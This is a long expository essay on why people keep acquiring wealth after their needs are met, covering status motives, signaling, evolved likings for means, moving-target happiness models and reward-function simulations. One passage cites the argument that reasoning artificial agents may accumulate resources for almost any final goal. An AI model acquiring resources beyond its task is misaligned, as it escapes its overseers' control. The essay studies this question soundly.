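# Why people acquire resources beyond what their evolved motives call for, and what this suggests about artificial agents

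## The question and the terms it needs

People acquire far more money, land, machines and influence than they need to survive. They do much of this through activities, such as trading shares or licensing patents, that did not exist while human motives were evolving. Evolutionary psychologists, economists, philosophers, psychologists of learning and social historians have all offered explanations, which may not agree.

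A woman sells her company for $50 million. She never needs to work again, because she could spend half a million a year for a century even if the money earned nothing. Eighteen months later she starts another company. It will hold patents, issue shares and rent computing power, and for some years it will take most of her waking hours and much of her savings.

The founder's second company needs explaining, though it can seem too natural to question. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, an introduction to the study of the mind as a product of natural selection, call this reaction "instinct blindness". They think people have it because the machinery behind ordinary motives works too smoothly to attract notice. Work usually pays for food, a house, children and old age, and she has already paid for all of these. Either her motive for starting the first company was never to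 have enough, or it was and another motive has since replaced it. Her own account may not settle the matter. If she says that she likes building things, that is probably true, but it doesn't explain why people like building things, or why she builds a company with shareholders rather than a boat in her garage.

### Three meanings of "beyond evolved motives"

An evolved motive is a want, such as hunger or the wish for status, that people have because of natural selection. Going beyond one's evolved motives can mean at least three things, and the founder may have done one of them without the others.

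The founder has more than her body needs. So do many people, as Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the goals of advanced artificial agents. But evolved motives include more than bodily needs, so this doesn't show that she has gone beyond them. Selection favors traits that increase reproduction, and survival matters only so far as it helps. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of a neural circuit that makes mothers risk death to save their children. It shortens lives on average but spreads anyway if its bearers leave more offspring. Lea and Webley, in *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006), list sexual drives, parental care and the need for companions alongside hunger and thirst as motives with plain evolutionary roots. If the founder wants to stand higher among other founders, she is still acting on an evolved motive when she acquires far more than her body needs.

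It could instead mean that she pursues things that did not exist when those motives evolved, such as shares, patents, computing power and money, which is only about three thousand years old. But a new object can serve an old motive. Lea and Webley point out that only humans spend effort on newspapers, but dogs sniff lampposts and chaffinches listen to each other's songs, and all of them are collecting information about their surroundings. Similarly, biologists are not puzzled that people buy houses, which provide shelter as a badger's sett does. Shares may also serve an old motive.

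New abilities are different from new wants. Cosmides and Tooby explain mathematics, driving and the use of computers as by-products of circuits that evolved to solve other problems, much as surfing is a by-product of the sense of balance needed to walk on two legs. This helps explain how the founder can run a company, but not why she wants to, since many people with excellent balance have no wish to surf.

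The most demanding meaning concerns goals that are not themselves the object of any evolved motive, such as landing on the moon or proving a theorem. People seem to want such things for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a more ordinary example, a man who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win. Some desires may be innate, perhaps those for adequate food or gentle touch, but this one can't be, because nobody is born with a concept of the Blue Jackets.

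Whether a goal serves an evolved motive depends a good deal on how we describe it. Lea and Webley treat scientific exploration as the curiosity of other animals carried much further, and on that view someone who works on a proof is following an evolved motive. We can test this by asking what she would give up. If a mathematician keeps working on a proof after learning that it will never carry her name, she is not working only for status, and perhaps not for status at all, though curiosity might still explain her persistence. If she also wants this particular theorem proved, and would refuse to satisfy her curiosity with another problem, it is hard to say which evolved motive the goal belongs to.

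### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to get something else. One thing can be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep if the child did badly. A rough way to separate the two is to suppose that the father would sleep soundly whatever happened. He would still want his child to do well, for the child's sake.

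A resource is anything that gives an agent more options when the agent controls it, such as food stores, money, land, energy, computing power, or allies. What counts as a resource changes with technology. Crude oil, for example, was useless to foragers who camped above it. An agent can also control a resource without using it. If the founder keeps 50 million dollars for the rest of her life and spends very little of it, the money will still have given her more options.

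Instrumental goals come from reasoning, conscious or not, according to an account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as relatively uncontroversial. Someone who wants one thing and concludes that a second thing would make it more likely comes to want the second thing too. The new desire is stronger the more she wants the first thing and the more she thinks the second would help.

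If the founder built her first company only to be secure, her desire for more money should have faded by now, because she has about as much security as money can provide and another million would add almost nothing to it. Yet she starts another company. So she may have other ends that more money would serve, or she may want money, or the getting of it, for its own sake.

She may also not want money much. Philosophers call a desire a "realizer" desire when someone wants a thing because it would be an instance of what she wants, rather than a means to it. If the founder's final goal is to spend her life building things, starting a company is one way of doing that, and the wealth is a side effect. Someone who looked only at her assets could not tell her from any other person who accumulates wealth.

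An instrumental goal does not have to feel like an urge. Bostrom observes that people in modern societies have reason to file their tax returns almost whatever else they want, but that no one would normally speak of a "drive" to file them. Similarly, a person could build up a large fortune as a chore that her plans require.

### Why people want what they want

What a person wants is a separate question from why selection left people wanting it. The answer to the second question depends on fitness, which is success in leaving copies of one's genes. Descendants count towards fitness, and so do other relatives, because they carry many of the same genes. A disposition to help relatives can spread for that reason. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that, strictly speaking, fitness belongs to inherited designs rather than individuals, because it is the outcome one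 would expect from a design, whatever the luck of one bearer. The number of children the founder has is therefore poor evidence about the origin of her motives.

Biologists call the two kinds of answer proximate and ultimate. A proximate explanation describes how a behaviour works, while an ultimate one explains why it exists (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*). Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, objects that biologists use these labels for two separate contrasts, one between immediate and historical causes and another between mechanism and adaptive function. He recommends giving up "ultimate cause" as ambiguous. It is safer to ask plainly how a behaviour works and why it exists.

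Hunger shows how different the answers can be. A hungry man at noon wants lunch, but selection left people with hunger because ancestors who ate too little had fewer children. The man need not have any view about children, and he is just as hungry if he has decided never to have any. The difference also shows up in behaviour, because some things satisfy the want without doing what it evolved to do. Lea and Webley's example is saccharin, which has much the same pull as natural sugar but is not a nutritive carbohydrate. Someone whose goal was nourishment, let alone descendants, would have no use for it.

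Tooby and Cosmides regard confusing these two levels as a persistent error in evolutionary writing. Because selection tends to favour whatever spreads genes, people mistakenly say that organisms have the goal of spreading their genes. Organisms actually have a collection of particular mechanisms, some of which seek goals such as food. People can also make the opposite error, by treating what someone consciously thinks about as an argument against an evolutionary explanation. The founder may truthfully say that she has never thought about mates or rank, but this does not rule out an evolutionary explanation of her ambition, just as the man's thoughts of lunch do not rule out an evolutionary explanation of hunger.

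The same thing can therefore be both a means and an end, depending on whether the question is about evolution or about a person's goals. Eating was a means to reproduction in the history of the species, but it is a final goal for the person eating. Selection might similarly have left people with a final goal of holding land or stores of food, because these were useful to their ancestors. Such people would want land or stores for their own sake, without having to reason that they are useful.

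The ancestral environment is the set of conditions under which selection produced a given motive. In their 1990 article, Tooby and Cosmides define it as a statistical composite of all the conditions that affected how well a particular trait worked, weighted by how often ancestors met them and how much they mattered for fitness. The composite differs from trait to trait, so the eye and language have different ancestral environments. Tooby and Cosmides deny that it is a place or a period, though it is popularly pictured as the African savannah. That picture has some basis, since they estimate that the human line spent well over 99 per cent of its history in small foraging bands of a few dozen people. Farming began about ten thousand years ago and the industrial revolution about two hundred, which leaves few generations for selection to build anything complex. Recent millennia can still be part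 of a trait's ancestral environment. Many adults among herding peoples can digest milk, for example, which Tooby and Cosmides accept as a minor exception to the rule that human adaptations are older than farming.

So there is no single ancestral world to measure the founder against. Anyone who traces her conduct to a wish for standing has to say what standing brought the people in whom that wish evolved. If they trace it to a liking for storing things instead, they have to say when storing things became an advantage.

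### Five explanations

She may be acting on ordinary evolved motives, such as a desire for standing, in an economy where companies are a new way to satisfy them. She may have an inborn liking for means, because selection left people wanting useful things, such as stored goods or control, for their own sake. She may have reasoned that her plans, whatever they are, will go better with more money. She may have turned a means into an end, so that after twenty years of working for money she wants the money, or the work of getting it, for its own sake. Or social institutions may be the main explanation, since investors, competitors and the customs of her trade reward founders who carry on and offer little to those who stop.

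All of these explanations can be true of her at once. A wish for standing could have sent her into business, where she worked out that capital would bring it, and the rules of the market could have kept her at it until the habit outlasted the reason. But each explanation implies that something different would make her stop. If she wants standing, she should lose interest in a fortune that nobody could ever know about. If she wants money for her plans, she should stop once they are fully paid for, whereas a woman who has come to want money for itself should carry on. If institutions explain her behavior, she should act quite differently in a society that rewarded something else.

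The answer matters to alignment theorists, who study how to make artificial agents pursue the goals their designers intend. If reasoning alone leads people to gather resources, other reasoning agents may do so too, as Bostrom expects of agents with a very wide range of final goals. If inherited drives are the cause, agents without those drives may not. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion article in Scientific American, takes the second view because AI systems never went through natural selection and so never needed to evolve a survival instinct.

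## Evolved motives at work in new surroundings

Evolutionary psychologists can explain the founder's second company using only evolved motives. On their account, she has the same motives as her ancestors but acts on them in a different world.

On this account, people have inherited particular mechanisms rather than a general goal of spreading their genes. Tooby and Cosmides call such a mechanism an adaptation if selection produced it because it solved a problem that ancestors faced repeatedly. Whether the mechanism still helps people reproduce today does not explain why they have it.

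One of Tooby and Cosmides's examples comes from Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy. These children later showed no sexual interest in one another. They attribute this to a mechanism for avoiding incest, which leads people to respond to anyone who shared their early childhood as a sibling. Sharing a childhood was a reliable sign of kinship among foragers, but in the kibbutz the mechanism put people off suitable partners who were not related to them. A researcher who assumed that people maximize fitness would look for a hidden reproductive advantage in this, and with enough ingenuity could always find one.

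Tooby and Cosmides argue that an all-purpose mechanism, such as a general goal of leaving descendants combined with the intelligence to pursue it, could not work. An act's effects on fitness lie far in the future, so people cannot observe them when choosing. They have to rely on cues that went along with reproductive success in the past, and a cue is informative only in certain kinds of environments. A rule that had to work in every possible environment could not rely on any cue.

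The argument suggests why few people read about genetics and decide to have as many children as possible, though it does not rule such people out. Tooby and Cosmides accept that people plan, and that planning has let humans live where their ancestors could not, but think the goals of those plans still come from ancestral cues. The founder's business plan could therefore be entirely new and still serve a very old goal.

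*Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a popular essay that takes its title from a line by Tooby and Cosmides, compares organisms with tools. A toaster does not redesign itself when someone tries to cram a whole loaf into it, because the purpose was in the designer's mind, not in the toaster. The comparison is loose, as the essay makes clear, since taste buds had no designer. They evolved over a long history in which people who liked sugar ate more of it and left more children.

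### Mismatch, in sweetness and in standing

Mismatch occurs when an evolved motive produces different results because surroundings have changed. Yudkowsky gives the example of sweetness. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce and badly needed, so a liking for them led people to the food that mattered most. The liking makes people want more of whatever resembles the sweet thing they have just eaten. Then people invented ice cream, which contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything a forager could have found. The same liking now makes people overweight. Overeating is too recent a problem for selection to have changed the taste buds much.

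The desire for sweetness is a poor model for the founder's desire for wealth in one respect, because even people who love ice cream stop after two or three bowls. A motive that could explain the pursuit of wealth without limit would need a stopping point that moves, or none at all, and the desire for status looks more promising.

In a band of forty people, someone who wanted to be the best hunter had perhaps ten rivals and knew them all. A hunter who became the best had nobody left to overtake, and everyone could see it. Suppose people with this wish feel good when they rise above those around them and bad when they fall below. In a country of ten million, if one person in forty is as good as the band's best hunter, there are 250,000 such people. The best pilot, lawyer or founder in a small town can open a newspaper and find thousands of people who have done better.

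Tooby and Cosmides point out that films, novels and television supply information about people to whom our evolved mechanisms respond as if they belonged to our own social world. They do not apply this idea to rivalry, but it may apply there too. For example, a founder may measure herself against a billionaire whom she knows only from newspapers and screens and will never meet.

People may also keep earning because money doesn't provide the cue that would make them feel they have enough. Tooby and Cosmides call it a promising hypothesis that prosperous but isolated women in industrial societies feel poor because the mechanism that gauges their resources responds to having relatives nearby who would help them, and only weakly to financial assets. A founder who felt poor for this reason could not cure the feeling with another million. This is only a hypothesis, though, and the whole explanation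 about standing is less certain than the one about sugar, because physiologists can examine a taste bud, but researchers have to infer the mechanism behind a wish for standing from what people do.

### The evidence for a status motive

In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) review research from psychology, sociology, economics and public health. They define status more narrowly than everyday usage does, as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give someone because she seems able to help them reach their goals. A manager who can fire her staff has power over them, but she has status only if they would take her advice even without that power. People often take wealth as a sign of competence, so it can bring status, but only to someone who has more than those around her. Among people who are equally rich, the founder's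 $50 million brings her no extra deference.

Anderson and colleagues call a motive fundamental if it meets four criteria. Satisfying it must affect lasting well-being and health, not just passing mood. It must drive many kinds of behavior in many settings. People must want its object for its own sake, so if status qualifies, it is a final goal. The motive must also appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

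There is fairly strong evidence linking status to well-being. In friendship groups, workplaces and neighborhoods, people one standard deviation higher in status were on average about 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. A study that followed MBA students into their first jobs suggests that this is not only because cheerful people attract respect. Students became happier if their standing rose in the move and less happy if it fell. However, they rated their own standing, so a good mood could have influenced both answers. In another study, researchers exposed 106 volunteers to a cold virus and then quarantined them for five days. Those who ranked themselves lower in their communities were more likely to fall ill.

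People can be harmed by lacking something they don't want for its own sake, such as vitamin C, so evidence about behavior matters more than evidence of harm. Anderson and colleagues report an analysis of 208 experiments on cortisol, a stress hormone, in which tasks that exposed people to the judgment of others produced a response more than three times as strong as tasks that did not. They also retell an anecdote about a company whose vice presidents had identical offices, each with a one-pen desk set. One of them switched to a two-pen set, and within four days all of them had three pens.

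Some psychologists think that people seek status only because they want others to like them. An experiment by Leary, Cottrell and Phillips, which Anderson and colleagues describe, tested the effects of status and acceptance separately. Participants received false reports of how many group members wanted them as leader and how many wanted them in the group at all. Each report changed their self-esteem independently of the other. This is good evidence that the wish for respect is more than a wish for acceptance. It does not show that people want respect for its own sake, since they could want it entirely for the influence, privileges and better access to scarce goods that status brings.

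Similarly, a motive can be widespread without having evolved. A survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries linked feeling respected to well-being in every region, and even villagers in a small traditional society in Fiji associated expressions of pride with high rank. High status also promotes fitness in many other social species. We would expect these findings if selection produced the desire for status. But Anderson and colleagues themselves say that the present rewards of status would probably produce a broad motive for it even if one rejected the evolutionary argument. If every society rewards status, people everywhere could learn to want it.

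### Why a contest for rank has no satiation point

A wish for rank works differently from a wish for food. Suppose five founders know one another and rank themselves by wealth, and the woman with $50 million is in the middle. The table lists their fortunes in millions of dollars and shows what happens to her rank as those fortunes change.

| | Ann | Ben | Founder | Dev | Eve | Founder's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
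| At the start | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | third |
| Everyone doubles | 20 | 60 | 100 | 140 | 180 | third |
| Only the founder doubles | 10 | 30 | 100 | 70 | 90 | first |
| Everyone else doubles | 20 | 60 | 50 | 140 | 180 | fourth |

When everyone doubles their wealth, the five founders' combined wealth rises from $250 million to $500 million, but their ranks stay the same. Overtaking Dev becomes harder, because the gap grows from $20 million to $40 million. If the five had been hungry and their food had doubled, all of them would have been better fed. Each founder still has a reason to double her wealth, because she would reach the top if only she doubled and lose a place if only she didn't. Tooby and Cosmides describe social competition as inherently zero-sum or worse.

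The example shows that a group of rank-seekers can never all be satisfied, but a single member still could be. If the founder had $5 billion in this circle, nobody could catch her for years, and a wish for rank alone would give her no reason to work. She would need rivals who were catching up, or a new circle of richer people to compare herself with. But she doesn't have to want first place for the contest to keep her busy, because even staying third would require her to grow her wealth as fast as the people behind her.

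People seem to care about rank as well as amounts. Economists have found that many would accept less money if it meant having more than others, and that people care more about their relative position in income and home size than in health and safety. In a laboratory experiment with 226 participants, *Striving for superiority* found that people felt better when they alone had high status than when others had it too. It is less clear how many people want the top rank. In one study that Anderson and colleagues cite, 88 per cent of participants wanted first or second place in a laboratory group, but when researchers asked about real workplaces, teams and clubs, only 55 per cent wanted to be at or near the top. Some of the others may have thought their group expected them to take a lower place.

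The desire for rank can also lead people to forgo money. If the founder wanted only to be the richest person she knew, she could move to a small town. The economist Robert Frank argued that the most productive employees accept less pay than their work is worth because they enjoy being at the top of their firm and would lose that place in a better one. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a raise for a more impressive job title, although answering did not require them to give one up. The status account predicts endless accumulation only where people compare wealth and their rivals are also getting richer.

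### Conspicuous consumption and signaling

Wealth cannot win respect if nobody knows about it. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Thorstein Veblen used "conspicuous consumption" to mean buying things mainly to show that one can afford them. According to the signaling account, this could work because a signal is convincing when it would be too expensive for someone who lacked the quality it advertises. Other people can't see the founder's bank balance, and anyone can claim to be rich, but a large yacht is evidence of a fortune because someone without a fortune could not keep it for long. When yachts become cheaper or rivals buy larger ones, the old yacht becomes weaker evidence, and the owner has to spend more to make the same impression.

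Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants saw photographs of people in nearly identical shirts, some of which carried a luxury brand. Participants rated the people wearing the luxury brand as more respected and more employable. People outside rich countries also buy visible luxuries. Among the Tsimane', who hunt and gather in the Amazon, men who earn more money spend a larger share of it on such goods, including watches and radios.

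Signaling explains spending better than it explains accumulation, since money spent on a yacht can't be invested. It can still contribute to accumulation, because people who keep having to outspend their rivals need a growing income, and because some assets are themselves visible. For example, the business press reports the valuation of a founder's company, so she can display her wealth without spending it.

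But where people admire generosity, the same wish can lead them to part with what they have. Among many peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast, chiefs competed for prestige by giving away their possessions at ceremonies called potlatches. Similarly, in another experiment in the review, participants who had just imagined a job with chances of promotion were more likely than others to choose environmentally friendly products over more luxurious ones.

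### Whether "status" can explain anything at all

A sceptic could object that status explains both why people amass goods and why they give them away. It could also explain why one millionaire drives a sports car and another, who wants to be admired for modesty, drives an old van. If the desire for status fits every possible behavior, it can't predict which one a person will choose.

Tooby and Cosmides hold that all behavior, whether or not it increases fitness, comes from adaptations or features linked to them. They list anonymous charitable work, gambling and romance novels among the activities that do not increase fitness. No single act could refute a theory this general, but Tooby and Cosmides (2015) reply that the predictions come from detailed models of particular mechanisms. Their 1990 article requires these models to describe an adaptation only in terms of things that existed when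 it evolved. This rules out a drive to own shares but allows a drive to win deference from companions, though researchers must still specify what wins deference.

Buss, Durkee and colleagues (2020) write that researchers know relatively little about the precise criteria by which people grant status. If a psychologist infers what a group admires from what its members strive for, she can't then use that admiration to explain the striving. She has to find out what the group admires in some other way, for example by asking its members whose advice they would take. In one university research group that Anderson and colleagues mention, status depended heavily on technical skill and not at all on income. The status account predicts that a member who wanted more status there would study harder instead of asking for a raise.

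The definition also requires an audience, which makes the status account testable. Participants in laboratory games give more to a common fund when others can see their contributions, and shoppers are more likely to choose "green" products in a store than alone online. These results fit the account, although people who are being watched may also give more because they fear reproach. People give less when nobody is looking, but many still give something, and a wish for respect does not obviously explain why.

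Secret accumulation would test whether people seek wealth mainly for status. Suppose that someone hides her fortune from everyone she knows, never spends it visibly, arranges for nobody to learn of it after her death, and keeps adding to it as eagerly as before. A wish for status could not be her main reason. A defender of the status explanation might reply that the motive evolved in small bands, where secrets were hard to keep, and so operates even without an audience. But people in the experiments do respond to whether anyone is watching, so the defender would have to explain why the lack of an audience makes no difference to her.

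There is little systematic evidence on secret accumulation of wealth. The experiments on visibility cover gifts and purchases, which take minutes, rather than decades of saving. Newspapers occasionally report that a person of modest habits has left millions, to the surprise of the neighbors. Such stories suggest that secret accumulation happens, but they don't show how common it is or whether the saver looked forward to the surprise. A better test would follow wealthy people who can choose between public and private ways of holding the same assets, and compare how hard they work for each.

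### The founder among other founders

The status account explains well why $50 million was not enough for the founder. She keeps her money after the sale, but her status depends on how useful other people think she could be to them. While she ran the first company, she could offer jobs, contracts and fresh knowledge of the trade. Eighteen months later, she has no jobs or contracts to offer, her knowledge is going out of date, and younger founders call less often. Her wealth does not make up for this, because many of the people whose respect she wants are as rich as she is, but a second company would make her worth consulting again.

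Her choice of project also depends on what her peers notice. She builds a company with shareholders rather than a boat in her garage because her peers follow companies and would not hear about the boat. If her peers were sailors, she might build the boat instead.

If this explanation is right, an advisory role that brought her as much respect as a second company should tempt her, even if it paid almost nothing. She should also lose much of her enthusiasm for the company if she had to run it under another name and could never tell anyone. If she turned down the advisory role, accepted the false name and went on buying land and computing power through agents, her motive could not depend on other people knowing what she had acquired.

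## Why natural selection would build in a desire for means

Suppose the founder keeps buying land and computing power in secret, though she already has more of both than her plans require. She may like having such things for their own sake, much as people like sweetness. The liking could be inborn, but it would be odd for selection to produce it, because someone who could reason and wanted only descendants would seek food, land and allies anyway, and would drop them whenever they stopped helping.

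Economists who study the evolution of preferences describe a person's wants with a utility function, which scores each outcome by how much she wants it. She chooses the option with the highest average score, given her beliefs about the odds. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that someone who fully understood the causes and odds in her world would do best with a utility function that counted only descendants. A separate taste for eating would only make her sometimes eat when she shouldn't. People do have such tastes, probably because they lack that full understanding.

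### Too few children to learn from

People can't find out in a single life which choices bring more children. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson 2001) models a person who chooses repeatedly between two ways of getting a living, like a gambler with two slot machines, and doesn't know at first what either yields. Each try gives her some amount to consume, and each level of consumption brings a certain average number of children. Robson proves that if she has a utility function that gives the right score to each level of consumption, a simple rule of thumb will give her the highest expected number of offspring over many tries, whatever the two options yield and without any beliefs about probabilities. He also proves the converse, that anyone following a rule that succeeds with every possible pair of options must choose as if she had this utility function.

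She could instead ignore consumption and count the children that followed each choice. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example of why this works badly. Option A brings two children with probability 2/3 and one child with probability 1/3, and option B does the reverse. Suppose she tries each option once and keeps the one that brought more children, tossing a coin if they tie. A brings more children with probability 4/9 and they tie with probability 4/9, so she keeps B, the worse option, one time in three. Someone born with a preference for A would choose it every time.

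People who experiment average 14/9 children from the option they settle on, and people with the inborn preference average 15/9. If the two options stayed the same for ten generations, this small difference would make the second group grow about twice as much as the first. The inborn preference does better because it reflects the results of the same trial among a great many ancestors.

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, compares a desire for means with the scores in Deep Blue, a chess program. Chess is too complicated for a program to follow every line of play to the end, so it looks a few moves ahead and then adds up points for the remaining pieces and the position. A queen matters only because it helps to win, but the program gives it points directly. Programmers could work out how many points to give it from the statistics of complete games. A desire for land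 might work like the points for a queen.

Scores also let a person use what she knows. Robson and Robalino point out that what food does for the body has stayed much the same over many generations, while the best place to find it changes too quickly for selection to track. A forager who wants food and decides for herself where to look uses both kinds of information. They compare this to a contract in which a firm's owner rewards a manager for results and leaves the daily decisions to her.

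### A liking that corrects a mistake

Samuelson and Swinkels work out how strong an inborn liking should be. In their model a person can accept or reject an option, such as a meal that is risky to get. She survives to reproduce with probability p if she accepts and q if she rejects. She sees only imperfect signs of p and q, and she turns both into estimates by the same rule. Let Δ be the true difference, p − q, and let δ be her estimate of it. Survival is worth 1 to her, and accepting is worth an extra amount y whatever happens afterwards. So she accepts whenever δ + y is above zero, although it would be best to accept whenever Δ is above zero. If higher estimates go with higher true differences on average, the best value of y satisfies

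E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The formula concerns cases where her estimate is exactly −y, so the liking leaves her undecided. In those cases, accepting and rejecting should be equally good on average. If accepting were better, people with a slightly stronger liking would survive more often, and the liking would spread. The best y is zero only if the two options are equally good on average when she thinks they are.

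Suppose the true difference averages a + bδ, with a and b both positive. The best strength for the liking is then a/b. If b is small, her estimates contain little information, so the liking has to be strong. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds. Hardly anyone can ever have had reliable information that it was a good idea to stop blinking.

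Their argument depends heavily on the assumption that selection could not simply have given people better beliefs. They defend this assumption by comparing a taste for carrots with knowledge of vitamin A. The taste can spread as the taste for sugar did, without anyone knowing why carrots are good for them. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects would require a far longer and less likely series of mutations. They admit that nobody uses one rule for every estimate, but the argument requires only that people have fewer rules than situations.

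The model also implies that selection would leave people with no inborn desire for many useful things. If someone enjoys sex and can see that courtship leads to it, she needs no separate desire for courtship. We should expect inborn desires only for means whose value people would otherwise misjudge.

### The forager who has never seen a famine

Stored food is a plausible case. Suppose famine comes at random, one winter in ten. A forager without stores always survives an ordinary winter and survives a famine winter half the time, so her true chance of surviving a year is 95 per cent. Gathering and guarding a store kills 2 per cent of those who do it each year, but nobody with a store starves. Her chance with a store is therefore 98 per cent, and she ought to keep one.

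She has seen five winters and estimates the chance of famine as the share of those winters that had one. The chance that she has seen no famine is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. The table does not account for famines killing some of the people who would remember them.

| Famines seen in five winters | Share of foragers | Estimated chance of famine | Estimated survival without a store | Does she store on her own estimate? |
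|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0% | 100% | No |
| One | 33% | 20% | 90% | Yes |
| Two or more | 8% | 40% or more | 80% or less | Yes |

A forager who has never seen a famine thinks that storing food would lower her chance of surviving each winter by 2 percentage points, when it would really raise it by 3. She would still store food if she valued having a store for its own sake at more than 0.02, on a scale where survival is worth 1. Over twenty winters, 67 per cent of people who always stored food would survive, compared with 36 per cent of people who never did. She might learn to store food from her first famine, but she would have a 50 per cent chance of dying in it.

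The foragers' average estimate of the danger is exactly one in ten, because those who have seen a famine overestimate it by enough to offset the others' underestimates. An inborn liking for storing still helps, because it leads people who underestimate the danger to store, while those who overestimate it would have stored anyway. Samuelson and Swinkels make the same point generally. Selection responds to the mistakes that change what someone does, and these can differ a good deal from her average mistake. The result therefore also depends on storing taking little effort. If the effort varied widely from year to year, the liking would often lead people to store when they shouldn't, and it might give no advantage.

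One objection is that she could ask her grandmother, who has only about a half per cent chance of having seen no famine in fifty winters. An inborn liking therefore adds little where young people learn from the old. It would matter more if famines were rarer. If famine came once in two hundred winters, someone who remembers fifty winters would have a 78 per cent chance of never having seen one. Samuelson and Swinkels have such cases in mind when they write that famine can follow even many generations of ample food. They contrast this with the movements of game, where a change over a couple of years is good evidence about the next year.

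They also suggest that we would want a thing more when it is in front of us. People leave cashews alone in the pantry but find it hard to resist a bowl of them on the table, and they would rather not see the bowl than see it and abstain. Selection could favour the discomfort of abstaining if people judge the risks of getting food better than they judge the value of eating it. The founder might feel something similar if an investor handed her an offer when she had no plans to raise money.

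### Fixed targets and moving ones

A liking for stores need not be a liking for ever larger stores. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, combine what ancestral experience favours with what a person has found out for herself. Let s be the amount of food that the ancestral record favours, t the amount that her own experience suggests, and λ the share of the total precision that comes from the ancestral record. In their simplest case the best amount to store is λs + (1 − λ)t. She will choose it if her utility is

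fitness − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)²

where x is the amount she stores. If the ancestral record favours 60 days of food, her own experience suggests 20, and the ancestral record is three times as precise, then λ is 3/4 and she will store 50 days' worth. She is willing to give up some expected offspring to do so, which makes the store partly a final goal for her. But the part of her utility that comes from the ancestral record makes her as uneasy with 90 days of food as with 30. Someone with this desire would stop.

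The desire can continue only if something moves the target. Rayo and Becker (2005; final version 2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, derive a moving target from two limits on the brain. Happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and people can't tell two options apart if the expected happiness from them is nearly the same. For example, a woman who gathers fruit might bring home 10 kilos on an average day if she does her best. If her happiness rose evenly from its minimum at zero kilos to its maximum at 100, the difference between 9 kilos and 10 would be only a hundredth of the range, and she might not feel it. Rayo and Becker prove that the most useful arrangement puts the whole change in happiness at one point, and that this point approaches the average result of her best effort as the imprecision becomes very small. She is then happy at or above 10 kilos and unhappy below it.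 They compare this with the pupil, which opens in the dark so that small differences in light remain visible.

What her best effort can achieve changes with her surroundings, so the point has to move with it. If conditions carry over from one period to the next, her own last result is the best guide, and she gets used to whatever she has. If she and her neighbours share the same weather, their average result shows how much was possible. When both things are true, the target becomes

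her last result + (her peers' average now − her peers' average last time)

Suppose the founder had $50 million last year, and her peers' average has since risen from $60 million to $66 million. She now needs $56 million to feel that she has done well. If her peers had stayed at $60 million, she would have needed only $50 million, even though they would still be richer. Rayo and Becker conclude that a neighbour who has always been richer should trouble us less than one who has recently pulled ahead.

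Someone who wants status also compares herself with others, but she needs them to know what she has. In this model, a person compares herself with others because their results are evidence of what she could have achieved. She could do this privately, so the model is compatible with accumulating wealth in secret.

Rayo and Becker assume part of what their model might seem to explain. They start with people who already care about their results, and they list wealth among the likely goals of our ancestors, along with health, sex and the well-being of friends and kin. The sudden jump in happiness also comes from simplifying assumptions, and they get a smoother curve if extreme happiness and unhappiness strain the body. A more serious difficulty is that a person who understood her own habituation might make less effort, because she would see that success today will raise the standard tomorrow.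 Rayo and Becker suggest that people may not foresee this, and cite psychologists who found that people underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances.

### Simulated creatures that value water and open boxes

These arguments rely on algebra and on the assumption that selection has had time to find the best solution. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) tested the idea by simulation. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Programmers normally choose the reward function, which defines what counts as a reward. Singh and colleagues instead tried thousands of reward functions, let a simulated creature learn under each one, and measured its fitness separately from the reward it received.

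In one simulation, the creature lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Which corners held them changed from one lifetime to the next. The creature gained a point of fitness for each step it was not hungry, and nothing for drinking. But it could not eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

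Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry creature −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, so it rewarded relieving thirst even though doing so added nothing to fitness. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalized thirst in this way. The creature did best when thirst lowered its reward by 0.04. When the penalty was much larger, it spent its time avoiding thirst and ate too seldom.

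Another simulation had two boxes in place of the food and water. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the creature opened the box and ate at the next step. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the creature did in that time could add to its fitness. Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best one made a half-open box less unpleasant to a hungry creature than any other situation. Creatures with this reward learned to open boxes during the foodless half and began eating as soon as food appeared. Creatures with rewards based only on fitness still had to learn how to get food from the boxes.

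The successful reward functions rewarded intermediate steps, which helped in two ways. The creature could learn from these rewards long before it could eat, and they built in facts that held in every lifetime, such as that water makes eating possible, though the creature still had to learn where the water was. With unlimited experience, this learning method would find the best behavior for any reward it received, so intermediate rewards are useful when the learner's time is limited. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue more generally that well-chosen internal rewards can improve an agent's performance by its designer's standards.

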